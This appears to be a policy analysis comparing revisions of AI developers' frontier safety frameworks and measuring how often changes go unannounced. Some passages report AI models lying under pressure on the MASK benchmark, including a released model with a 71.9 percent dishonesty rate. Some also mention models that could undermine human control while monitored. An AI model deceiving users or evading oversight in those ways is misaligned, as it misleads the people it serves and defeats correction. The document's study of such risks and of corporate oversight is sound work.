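Google loosened its framework less. It removed the second of its two illustrative levels for deceptive models, which covered a model that could undermine human control even while Google monitored its output. In version 3.0, Google's only response to that level was future research, but OpenAI's tests of Astra later showed that the danger is no longer remote. Google may also skip full capability tests before a small, private release if a governance body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. It now promises to "review" the framework at least once a year, whereas before it promised to "update" it.

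Version 3.1 is thus one of the few revisions by a major developer that strengthened a framework in more ways than it weakened it. It is also the first version of Google's framework with a changelog. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, counted six items in the changelog, three of them editorial. The changelog covers the tracked levels and the new security standard, but omits the removal of the second deception level, the exemption for small releases and the change from "updated" to "reviewed." According to the GovAI review, version 3.1 was the only version without its own press release, though Google added a short note about it to the September 2025 announcement.

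The new section on governance does not name replacements for the councils that Google stopped naming. Google writes that it has defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization," but it does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The framework is also vague about when outside experts will be involved. Google does use them in practice, and the Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

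Google does not appear to have published a version later than 3.1 by early December 2026. Rijo found 3.1 still listed as the newest on September 23, and in October Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both critical and tracked levels.

### What the deleted number was worth

The argument that Google lowered protection is that removing "e.g. 2x" gave the company more discretion. Google would previously have had to explain why a doubling did not count as substantial, but now it could wait for progress to triple and still comply. The baseline can also rise over time. Whether a model reaches the threshold matters because, under version 3.1, Google recommends level 3 security for a model that does and requires a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use.

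On the other hand, the 2x figure was only an example and never bound Google, and the word "substantially" remains in the text. Google could now decide that an acceleration of 1.5 times is enough and act sooner than the old example implied. The old baseline ended in 2024, so it would also have become dated. Anthropic replaced its own fixed baseline in April 2026, although it kept the doubling. Google has given no reason for its edit, and nothing it has published shows that it has since tolerated an acceleration that the old wording would have covered.

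On this evidence, deleting the number made the threshold harder to verify, but we cannot tell whether it also raised the threshold. The change from "can or has been used" to "has been used" more clearly weakened it, though this is easier to overlook because no number was involved. Suppose tests show in January that a new model could double the pace of research, and Google needs six months of use to confirm it. Under version 2.0, the recommendation for stronger security would apply in January, but under the later versions it would not apply until July, after the model had already helped Google make a year's worth of progress in six months. Google's alert thresholds are meant to give warning before then, and it may add safeguards early, but the text does not require the higher level of security until the acceleration has happened.

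## Meta and xAI: a release ban relaxed and a numerical limit dropped

xAI deleted a number that it had called its criterion for releasing a model, whereas the multiplier that Google deleted had only been an example. xAI has not published an account of this or any other revision. In April 2026, Meta relaxed its rules for what must happen after it rates a model as dangerous, but it described the change in a changelog and added dozens of new commitments in the same revision.

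### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta (2025) organized its first framework, dated February 3, around catastrophic outcomes, from which it derived threat scenarios and the abilities to test for.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor, keeps this design. One of its outcomes is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group gains the scientific skill to carry out complex laboratory work. Model abilities that would help the group include graduate-level scientific knowledge and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. Meta starts from outcomes because it expects them to change less than the abilities of its models.

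In 2025 Meta promised not to release a model it rated high, meaning one that gave "significant uplift" toward a catastrophe. The critical rating, which could halt development, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

The word "uniquely" made the critical rating depend on what competitors had released. Suppose a new Meta model could guide an untrained group through every step of a chemical attack. It would uniquely enable the attack if no other tool could do this, but not if a competitor had released an equally capable model a week earlier.

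This makes some sense, because people would still have the first model if work on the second stopped. But if two companies with the same rule released similar models, each could cite the other's model as evidence that its own was not unique. A Meta model that avoided the critical rating in this way could still be rated high, in which case Meta could keep developing it but not release it.

By March 28, 2025, Meta had replaced the framework file without changing its version number or date. Zhu compared the two copies and found two material changes. The February file covered models that matched or exceeded the abilities of leading models, while the March file covered only those that exceeded them. If a company is trying to catch up, its best new model may only equal the leaders', and the March file would not cover it.

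The other change was to the ban on releasing high-risk models. In February the ban applied to models that gave significant uplift toward a catastrophic outcome, and in March to models that gave significant uplift toward a threat scenario. This probably made the rule stricter, since Meta would no longer have to judge whether a scenario would end in catastrophe. Meta's later changelog has entries for February 2025 and April 2026 but none for March 2025.

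### "Deploy with mitigations"

The April 2026 changelog gives the old and new measures for each rating.

| Rating | 2025 | 2026 | Main condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" | Safeguards depend on test results and the form of release |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Safeguards must reduce the risk to that of a moderate model |
| Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with mitigations" | The same condition for release; development may continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

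The change for high-risk models is smaller than the labels suggest. The 2025 ban also told Meta to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and an early commentary, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, took this to mean that Meta could then release the model. Both versions therefore allow a release if the safeguards are good enough. Zhu classified the change as a weakening that includes some strengthening. Meta now requires "strong additional evidence" that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse will withstand attacks.

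The protection this gives depends on what Meta accepts as moderate risk. In Meta's example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons work. The minimum falls to 40 percent when testers use a typical range of jailbreaks, so a model could answer up to 60 percent of those requests unsafely and still meet the example standard. Such a model does not seem to fit Meta's definition of moderate risk, which is that the model "could not substantially contribute" to an attack. However, Meta allows for a higher minimum where the danger is greater.

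Meta states the condition for continuing to develop a critical model in two ways. Its table of thresholds requires the risk to be within acceptable levels, which Meta does not define. The main text is more specific and requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating. Either can also decide that a model is ready for release, though the Chief AI Officer must also approve it.

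Meta also changed the main standard for both high and critical ratings from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to", according to the changelog. A model substantially contributes if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if other tools would also work. This tightens the framework by allowing more models to be rated critical. The change is smaller for high-risk models, because "significant uplift" was already enough for that rating in 2025. Part of the critical definition still uses "uniquely enable", for risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned form of release.

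The new text also makes competitors matter less when Meta decides which outcomes to cover. Meta now compares an outcome with what people could achieve without general-purpose AI, whereas in mid-2025 the comparison was with what other leading models made possible. The changelog does not mention this stricter baseline. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the comparison group use existing AI models, so the baseline in those studies can still change as new models are released.

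### What Meta added

Zhu counted 81 material changes between the 2025 and 2026 versions. Of these, 57 were new commitments, 13 strengthened existing ones, and 11 weakened or removed them. The changelog clearly identified seven of the 13 strengthened commitments and five of the 11 weakened or removed ones.

The scope of Meta's framework is now broader than it was before Meta narrowed it in March 2025. It covers any new model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also covers any model that equals one Meta has already found dangerous, and any model trained with at least 10^26 calculations.

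Meta added loss of control as a risk area, which covers losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. The first could happen, for example, if AI research moved so fast that Meta's testers could not keep up. Like Google, Meta refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates," but it also suggests how to measure this. Over 18 months, models would have to saturate (reach roughly the highest useful score on) at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's release. Outsiders could check much of this from public scores, which they cannot do with Google's version.

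Meta keeps a model's cybersecurity rating at moderate if the model scores below 75 percent in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high until harder tests are complete. Even a model that usually fails on a single attempt can reach this threshold. If the challenges are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeds on only 13 percent of single attempts will solve 75 percent of the challenges within ten.

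Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model. Each report must contain test results, the safeguards Meta used and its reasons for releasing the model. If Meta redacts something, it must explain why as far as it safely can. It will also publish a description of how it wants its models to behave and tests of whether they do, and it is developing a protocol for employees to report violations. Meta promised to give authorities summaries of the risk from internal use, but only "as appropriate."

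Meta does not connect the revision to a particular model. The rules cover plans ranging from internal use and trials on a small share of users to closed products and downloadable weights. One argument for replacing a flat ban is that these plans allow different safeguards. Meta can monitor and filter a closed service but not a model that people have downloaded, so it requires testers to assume stronger attackers when it plans an open release. But Meta does not give this or any other reason for dropping "Do not release," even though it promises in the same document to justify its revisions in the changelog.

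### xAI's limit on lying

In its February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) planned to measure risk with public benchmarks. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and its limits were placeholders with sample figures. In August, xAI replaced it with a framework that covered current models. The table shows how the numerical limits changed.

| What xAI measured | February 2025 draft | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
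|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the MASK benchmark | Example limit of under 50 percent | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Whether a model values power or its own spread, or resists changes to its values | Example limits on four scores | No number | No number |
| Dangerous knowledge and hacking skill | Example limits on six benchmarks | No number | No number |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | No number | Under 1 in 20 | No number |

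MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally, then ask it again in a setting that encourages a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The answer counts as a lie if the model tells the tourist yes but says no when asked neutrally. In August 2025, xAI made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK its "risk acceptance criteria" for loss of control.

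A critic at the blog AI Lab Watch objected to almost every part of this in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. One objection was that the limit was lax even on its own terms, because answers that were not lies could still be evasions or refusals. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, had lied in 63 percent of cases and been honest in only 14 percent. Under the new limit, a model could pass while lying 49 percent of the time and evading or refusing in most other cases.

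The critic's larger objection was that MASK measures the wrong thing. A model that calls itself a zookeeper's assistant and invents a mammoth is doing what its instructions encourage. Loss of control is more likely to involve a model that pursues goals of its own but behaves well in tests, so a good score would be little evidence of safety, and even less if the model had been trained to score well on MASK. The critic thought no existing benchmark could provide much evidence against this kind of misalignment.

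These objections are convincing, but the limit did let outsiders catch xAI exceeding it. The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that it did not expect wide use of the model as a general assistant. The critic pointed out that the criterion had no exception for either case. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI had said that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk shown by one benchmark, so the release may not have broken the policy as a whole. But in the explanation the critic quotes, xAI argued that the risk was low and did not mention this clause.

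xAI had also weakened its commitment to outside testing between February and August 2025. In the xAI draft, the company promised that both internal and qualified external testers would attack its safeguards. By August it promised only to keep evaluating and improving them. It still cited outside assessments of its models' hacking ability, so the change did not mean that all external testing had stopped. In the same revision, xAI changed several planned emergency measures from things it "would" do to things it "may" do, including notifying the police of an imminent threat and shutting down a dangerous system.

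### From a number to a judgment

In its December 2025 revision, xAI kept both numerical limits but replaced its own figures for deaths and damage with California's. It also added periodic audits of whether it was following the framework, and a review of catastrophic risks before it used a model extensively inside the company. Zhu counted three strengthened commitments, one weakened commitment and five new ones in this revision.

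The version of xAI's framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, removed the limits on lying and on answers to restricted questions, along with the names of the benchmarks. xAI now considers test results and other evidence, then decides whether each risk is acceptable with a "margin of security." The framework refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk but does not list them, so nobody can tell from the document alone what dishonesty rate would be too high.

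Some of the June changes made the framework stronger. The old limits applied only to deployment, but xAI must now also judge the risks acceptable before it continues developing a model. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and has added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Its security planning now covers insiders and state-backed attackers, whereas xAI previously claimed protection only against a motivated attacker without state support. For cyberattacks, it now describes filters and monitoring as well as training its models to refuse. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments and ten new ones, against 24 that xAI weakened or removed.

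xAI has not explained any of this. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account for any of its four revisions, which together contained 88 material changes. Much of the June terminology comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which xAI cites, but the company does not say why it could not have kept its numbers alongside the new wording.

The company's ownership also changed during this period. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, reported in February that Elon Musk's SpaceX was acquiring it. The June framework, the latest in Zhu's collection, uses the name xAI LLC, but the Associated Press was calling the company SpaceXAI by September.

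### Which company is easier to check

Meta's 2026 revision is easier for outsiders to understand than xAI's. Meta's changelog shows that the company no longer has a flat ban on releasing high-risk models, so readers can ask what safeguards now make a release acceptable. If Meta keeps its promise to publish preparedness reports, outsiders will also see evidence for each decision. In its June framework, xAI says it will document its assessments but does not commit to publishing them. It also dropped its earlier section on public transparency, which listed information it might publish, including benchmark results.

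Meta compares less favorably on firm limits. It also uses MASK, and gives "at least 40%" as an example of an acceptable score for models that can already do substantial software tasks unaided. It does not specify whether that means 40 percent honest answers or 40 percent answers that are not lies. Under either reading, a model that lied in 55 percent of its answers and was honest in the rest would pass, though it would have failed xAI's old test. Meta also calls the figure illustrative and subject to revision, so a model could score below it without clearly breaking the framework.

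xAI's old limit was firmer, and Grok Code Fast 1 shows both what that was worth and what it was not. Outsiders could compare a published score with a published limit, and xAI had to explain the difference, but it released the model anyway. Losing the limit probably removed little direct protection against loss of control. It did remove the easiest way to show that xAI had departed from its own policy.

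A company can also announce one revision but leave another hard to trace. xAI put new dates on its December and June frameworks, so anyone who compares them can see that it dropped the numerical limit. Meta narrowed its framework in March 2025 but kept the February file's version number and date, so a reader needed a saved copy of that file to discover the change.

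## How much change goes unannounced

OpenAI, Google and Meta all made material changes to their frameworks that they left out of their changelogs. To measure how common this is, Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have one. The collection has 43 texts, including nine files that a developer replaced without giving the new file its own version number. Seven developers have published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, counting a commitment once for each pair it appeared in.

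When developers described a revision to their framework, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. The share falls to 30 percent if vague mentions count as identifying a change.

### Comparing two versions step by step

Anyone can repeat Zhu's method with two versions of a framework and the developer's published account of what it changed. A small commitment from Microsoft shows how the method works.

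1. List every commitment in the older version. A commitment is any sentence in which the developer undertakes to do something, so "we may notify" counts as well as "we will notify." A present-tense description of the developer's practice counts as a firm commitment. Microsoft's 2025 framework promised a discussion every six months of how to improve the framework.
2. Find the passage in the newer version that covers the same subject, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. If there is none, check the developer's related documents. Then list the commitments that appear only in the newer version. Microsoft's 2026 framework promises the discussion at least every twelve months.
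3. Decide whether the change is material, and in which direction it goes. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a result. The commitment may be retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Microsoft weakened its commitment by halving the minimum number of discussions.
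4. Read only the revision account, and ask whether it tells you that this commitment changed in this direction. Microsoft's changelog has an entry about "adjusting the update cadence." A reader would learn that the schedule had changed but not that reviews could become less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" counts as announced, because its changelog gives both phrases. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, and did not mention the change in its announcement.

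Zhu calculates two rates from these codes:

Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 by giving readers a rough idea of where to look, and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67 percent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, is 31 percent (27 of 86).

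### Results for each revision

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account that Zhu could check. The others were all xAI's.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
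| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
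| **All eight** | | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

The 95 percent confidence interval is 59 to 69 percent for the overall strict rate and 26 to 35 percent for the lenient one. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the 392 changes are independent, when all the changes in one revision share the same changelog or announcement.

The totals also depend on which revisions they include. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. Zhu left out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline (a copy of the new text with every edit marked), and including them would lower both rates. The sample also omits two revisions that Zhu classifies as having no redline, Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

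Developers rarely left changes to thresholds and testing triggers out of their accounts, but they often described them vaguely. Of 60 such changes, 18 percent counted as silent on the lenient reading and 60 percent on the strict one. In a typical case, Google said it had "sharpened" its capability definitions without mentioning that it had deleted the multiplier. The strict rate was 53 percent for changes to what a developer must do after a test result and 78 percent for changes to governance. Zhu did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

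The share of changes that go unannounced also depends on how finely a researcher divides the text. Suppose a company changes five commitments in one section and announces only one of them. The unannounced share is 80 percent if the researcher counts commitments but zero if the researcher counts sections, because readers know that something in the section changed. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The rates by section are more relevant to someone deciding which sections to reread, and the rates by commitment to someone who relies on a particular promise.

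Of the nine file replacements, only Meta's in March 2025 made material changes. In one of the others, Google corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname.

### Redlines and longer explanations

Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's April 2026 change from version 3.0 to 3.1, to check whether the redline left anything out. Anthropic described the revision on its website as "two minor updates" to the text. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, with four commitments weakened and one added.

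The redline marks all five changes. Without it, readers would have had only the website entry and the policy's changelog, which together identify three. The changelog also mentions a change in how Anthropic uses employees' feedback on its Risk Reports, but not the direction of that change. Neither text mentions the fifth, a change to the comparison that determines whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model. Without the redline, the rate of unannounced change would therefore be two in five on the strict count, which includes the feedback change, and one in five on the lenient count, which does not.

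Redlines leave more work to the reader. This one had 15 marked passages, six of them purely editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five material changes. Zhu defines the rate of unannounced change as zero for redlined revisions, but under the test for other accounts, those two changes might count as only partly announced. A redline would also have been less useful for version 3.0, because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and almost every line would have been marked as new.

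Anthropic published an account of version 3.0 of its framework that was more than 14,000 words long, but it identified a smaller share of its changes than Google DeepMind did in its 358-word account of version 3.1. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments but did not list each one it had loosened.

Lists did somewhat better than narrative accounts, with a strict rate of 61 percent compared with 70 percent. But if the labels "list" and "narrative" were shuffled among the eight revisions, a gap at least this large would appear in 13 percent of the possible arrangements, so Zhu does not treat the difference as established.

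Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account, because accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58). This evidence is also weak. Bigger revisions need more items, and the correlation nearly disappears, at −0.13, when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. Microsoft published six items for 21 changes and OpenAI published twelve for 42, which is the same ratio, but Microsoft's strict rate was 86 percent and OpenAI's was 57 percent, so the content of the items seems to matter more than their number.

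Anthropic's separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, has a detailed changelog covering four versions. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not check the changelog against the earlier text.

### Weakened and strengthened commitments

Zhu also recorded the direction of each change. The last two columns in this table use the strict reading, so they include changes that the developer only partly announced.

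| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakenings not clearly announced | Strengthenings not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 45% | 60% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 77% | 75% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 63% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 100% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 100% | 20% |
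| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 55% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 89% | 75% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 91% | 75% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

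When developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75 percent of the time (interval 70 to 80 percent). The result does not depend on any one developer, since the share stays between 67 and 78 percent whichever one is left out.

The share of changes counted as weakenings depends partly on a coding rule. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, as Meta's new rule for high-risk models did. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share is 70 percent. If they all counted as strengthenings, it would be about 58 percent, still a majority.

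The 75 percent figure also excludes the 173 commitments developers added. With these included, weakenings are slightly less than half of all material changes. Naver's additions are overcounted because only a summary of its first framework is available in English, but most of the new commitments came from other companies.

Neither calculation measures how much protection changed, because Anthropic's promise to pause and Microsoft's six-monthly discussion each count as one commitment. Weakening a framework's text also doesn't necessarily make a developer's practice riskier. OpenAI dropped a promise of independent audits that, according to Stein-Perlman, it had already ignored. A developer could also keep its wording and put less effort into following it.

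Zhu found that developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were also more likely to go unannounced in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, all except Anthropic's first.

This finding is tentative because the gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which counts vague mentions as announcements. On that reading, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74). Developers omitted both kinds of change at about the same rate, but were more often vague about the weakenings they did mention.

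The strict result (p = 0.022) comes from a test that treats every change as independent. Zhu says elsewhere in the study that this kind of test overstates precision because changes cluster within revisions. The count of seven in eight also depends on a few coding decisions. In four of the seven, developers made only two to four strengthenings, and coding one more of them as not clearly announced would reverse the gap.

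Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the pooled gap between weakenings and strengthenings. It clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without its two revisions, 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings were silent on the strict reading, and the gap falls from 18 percentage points to 6. The evidence that weakenings are announced less often than strengthenings is therefore much stronger for Google DeepMind than for the industry as a whole.

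### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the coding rules and had a Claude model apply them. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually and spot-checked 45 of the others, which led to one correction. No other person coded the documents independently.

Three further runs by the same model showed that silent changes were hard to separate from partly announced ones. Zhu re-examined 249 disputed results and had new copies of the model recode them without seeing the earlier answers. This lowered the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 percent to 64 percent. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a mention.

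Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less about whether the developer had announced it, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, against Zhu's 58 percent, so the disagreements changed the overall figure only slightly. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

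One case shows how much judgment the coding requires. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them well enough, but version 3.0 has no such promise. Anthropic didn't mention deleting weights in its announcement, though it did say it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments." Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced and later as announced. A stricter coder could reasonably call it partly announced or even silent, since few readers would infer from that phrase that Anthropic had dropped this promise.

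Zhu published the texts, the codes and the reason for each code, so critics can recode any entry and recalculate the rates. A second human coder would be the most useful addition.

### Why an account might leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. The first is "structural secrecy", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a large organization, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the small departures from the rules add up. In the case of a safety framework, this would mean that the people who write the changelog describe the changes they planned and overlook the edits colleagues made along the way.

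The other explanation is decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. An organization may keep formal rules that satisfy outsiders while its work follows different priorities. Such a company would probably publicize the commitments it adds and say less about those it loosens.

Structural secrecy fits the large number of partly announced changes, since people tend to remember a revision by its themes. But it doesn't explain why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings, so Zhu thinks decoupling fits that difference better. The difference is small outside Google DeepMind, so the case for decoupling across the industry is weak.

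A gap could also have a simpler cause, which is that someone who summarizes a revision by reading only the new document will notice new provisions but not missing ones. Removed commitments did have a high strict rate, at 74 percent, but this is based on only 31 cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who wrote each account and what they knew about the edits. None of the explanations requires an intention to mislead, and Zhu does not claim there was one.

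### Scoring frameworks and watching for edits

Comparing versions of a framework shows how it has changed but not whether it was good to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 percent and G42 third with 24 percent. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and xAI 16 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework.

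The low scores partly reflect the demanding standard. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. This helps put Zhu's results in context, because a company that weakens a strong commitment may still promise more than one that has never revised a weak framework.

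The scores can miss changes to a threshold because developers score higher for having a clear one, whether or not it is set at a sensible level. If a company raised its harm definition from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, its score might stay the same, whereas Zhu's method would count the increase as a material change.

Scores also become outdated. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still included the commitment to pause. Of the five developers covered in detail here, only OpenAI still uses the framework they scored. They compared old and new versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that several scores had fallen because firm language had become discretionary. They warned that without changelogs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening.

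The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, looks for changes to their policies as they happen and logs them, including unannounced ones, on its Watchtower dashboard. The dashboard covers more than safety frameworks. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honor them. The deletion alone did not show that Anthropic had changed its practice.

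Watchtower also records apparent violations, which neither Zhu's method nor a score would detect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Adler both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI narrowed a commitment by reinterpreting it, and comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change.

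In the same month, Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had done more testing. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode had been running on this model before it was announced.

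Watchtower collects notable cases but doesn't count the ordinary ones. Gallagher concludes that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model, but a list of suspected violations can't show how often that happens. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, is evidence against that conclusion. Zhu's rates have a proper denominator, but they describe only what companies wrote.

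## What disclosure laws and outside reviewers can and cannot reveal

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large AI developers to give reasons when they materially change their safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule for the companies that signed it. Neither requires a company to list every change. Even a complete list would miss cases where a company keeps a threshold's wording but reads it differently or accepts weaker evidence for it. Outsiders can find these cases only if the company discloses them or lets an outside reviewer investigate.

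### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But as Zhu notes, the statute doesn't define "material modification," so each company makes the first judgment about whether a change requires a justification.

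New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's rule on revisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general may then seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and the company must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

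The AI Office may also see more than the public does. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so outsiders cannot compare complete versions.

xAI's June 2026 revision could test the California rule. The company had presented its previous version as complying with SB 53, and Zhu found no published explanation for the removal of its numerical limit on lying. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and xAI may have given its reasons somewhere that Zhu did not find. It could also argue that the modification was not material, but that would be hard to maintain about a number it had called its criterion for releasing a model.

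### Reasons without a list

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a company revised its framework, from an enumeration, which lists each changed commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker. A company might justify an edit by writing, "We updated our biological threshold to reflect current threat models," without alerting readers that it had weakened a commitment. An enumeration would reveal the weakening by stating, "A model must now help with every step instead of any step, so fewer models will meet the threshold."

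Microsoft's entry on "adjusting the update cadence" gives a reason, "to align with regulatory obligations," but omits that the interval went from six months to twelve. The EU Code's minimum is also one framework assessment every twelve months. If that is the obligation Microsoft meant, a legal minimum led it to relax its own stricter promise.

California's rule has not obviously made companies' accounts of their revisions more complete. Developers failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes in three revisions made before the rule took effect, and 67 percent in five made afterward. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from so few revisions. The comparison is also a poor test of the rule because the later revision with the most changes, Anthropic's version 3.0, was to a different document from the one Anthropic uses to comply.

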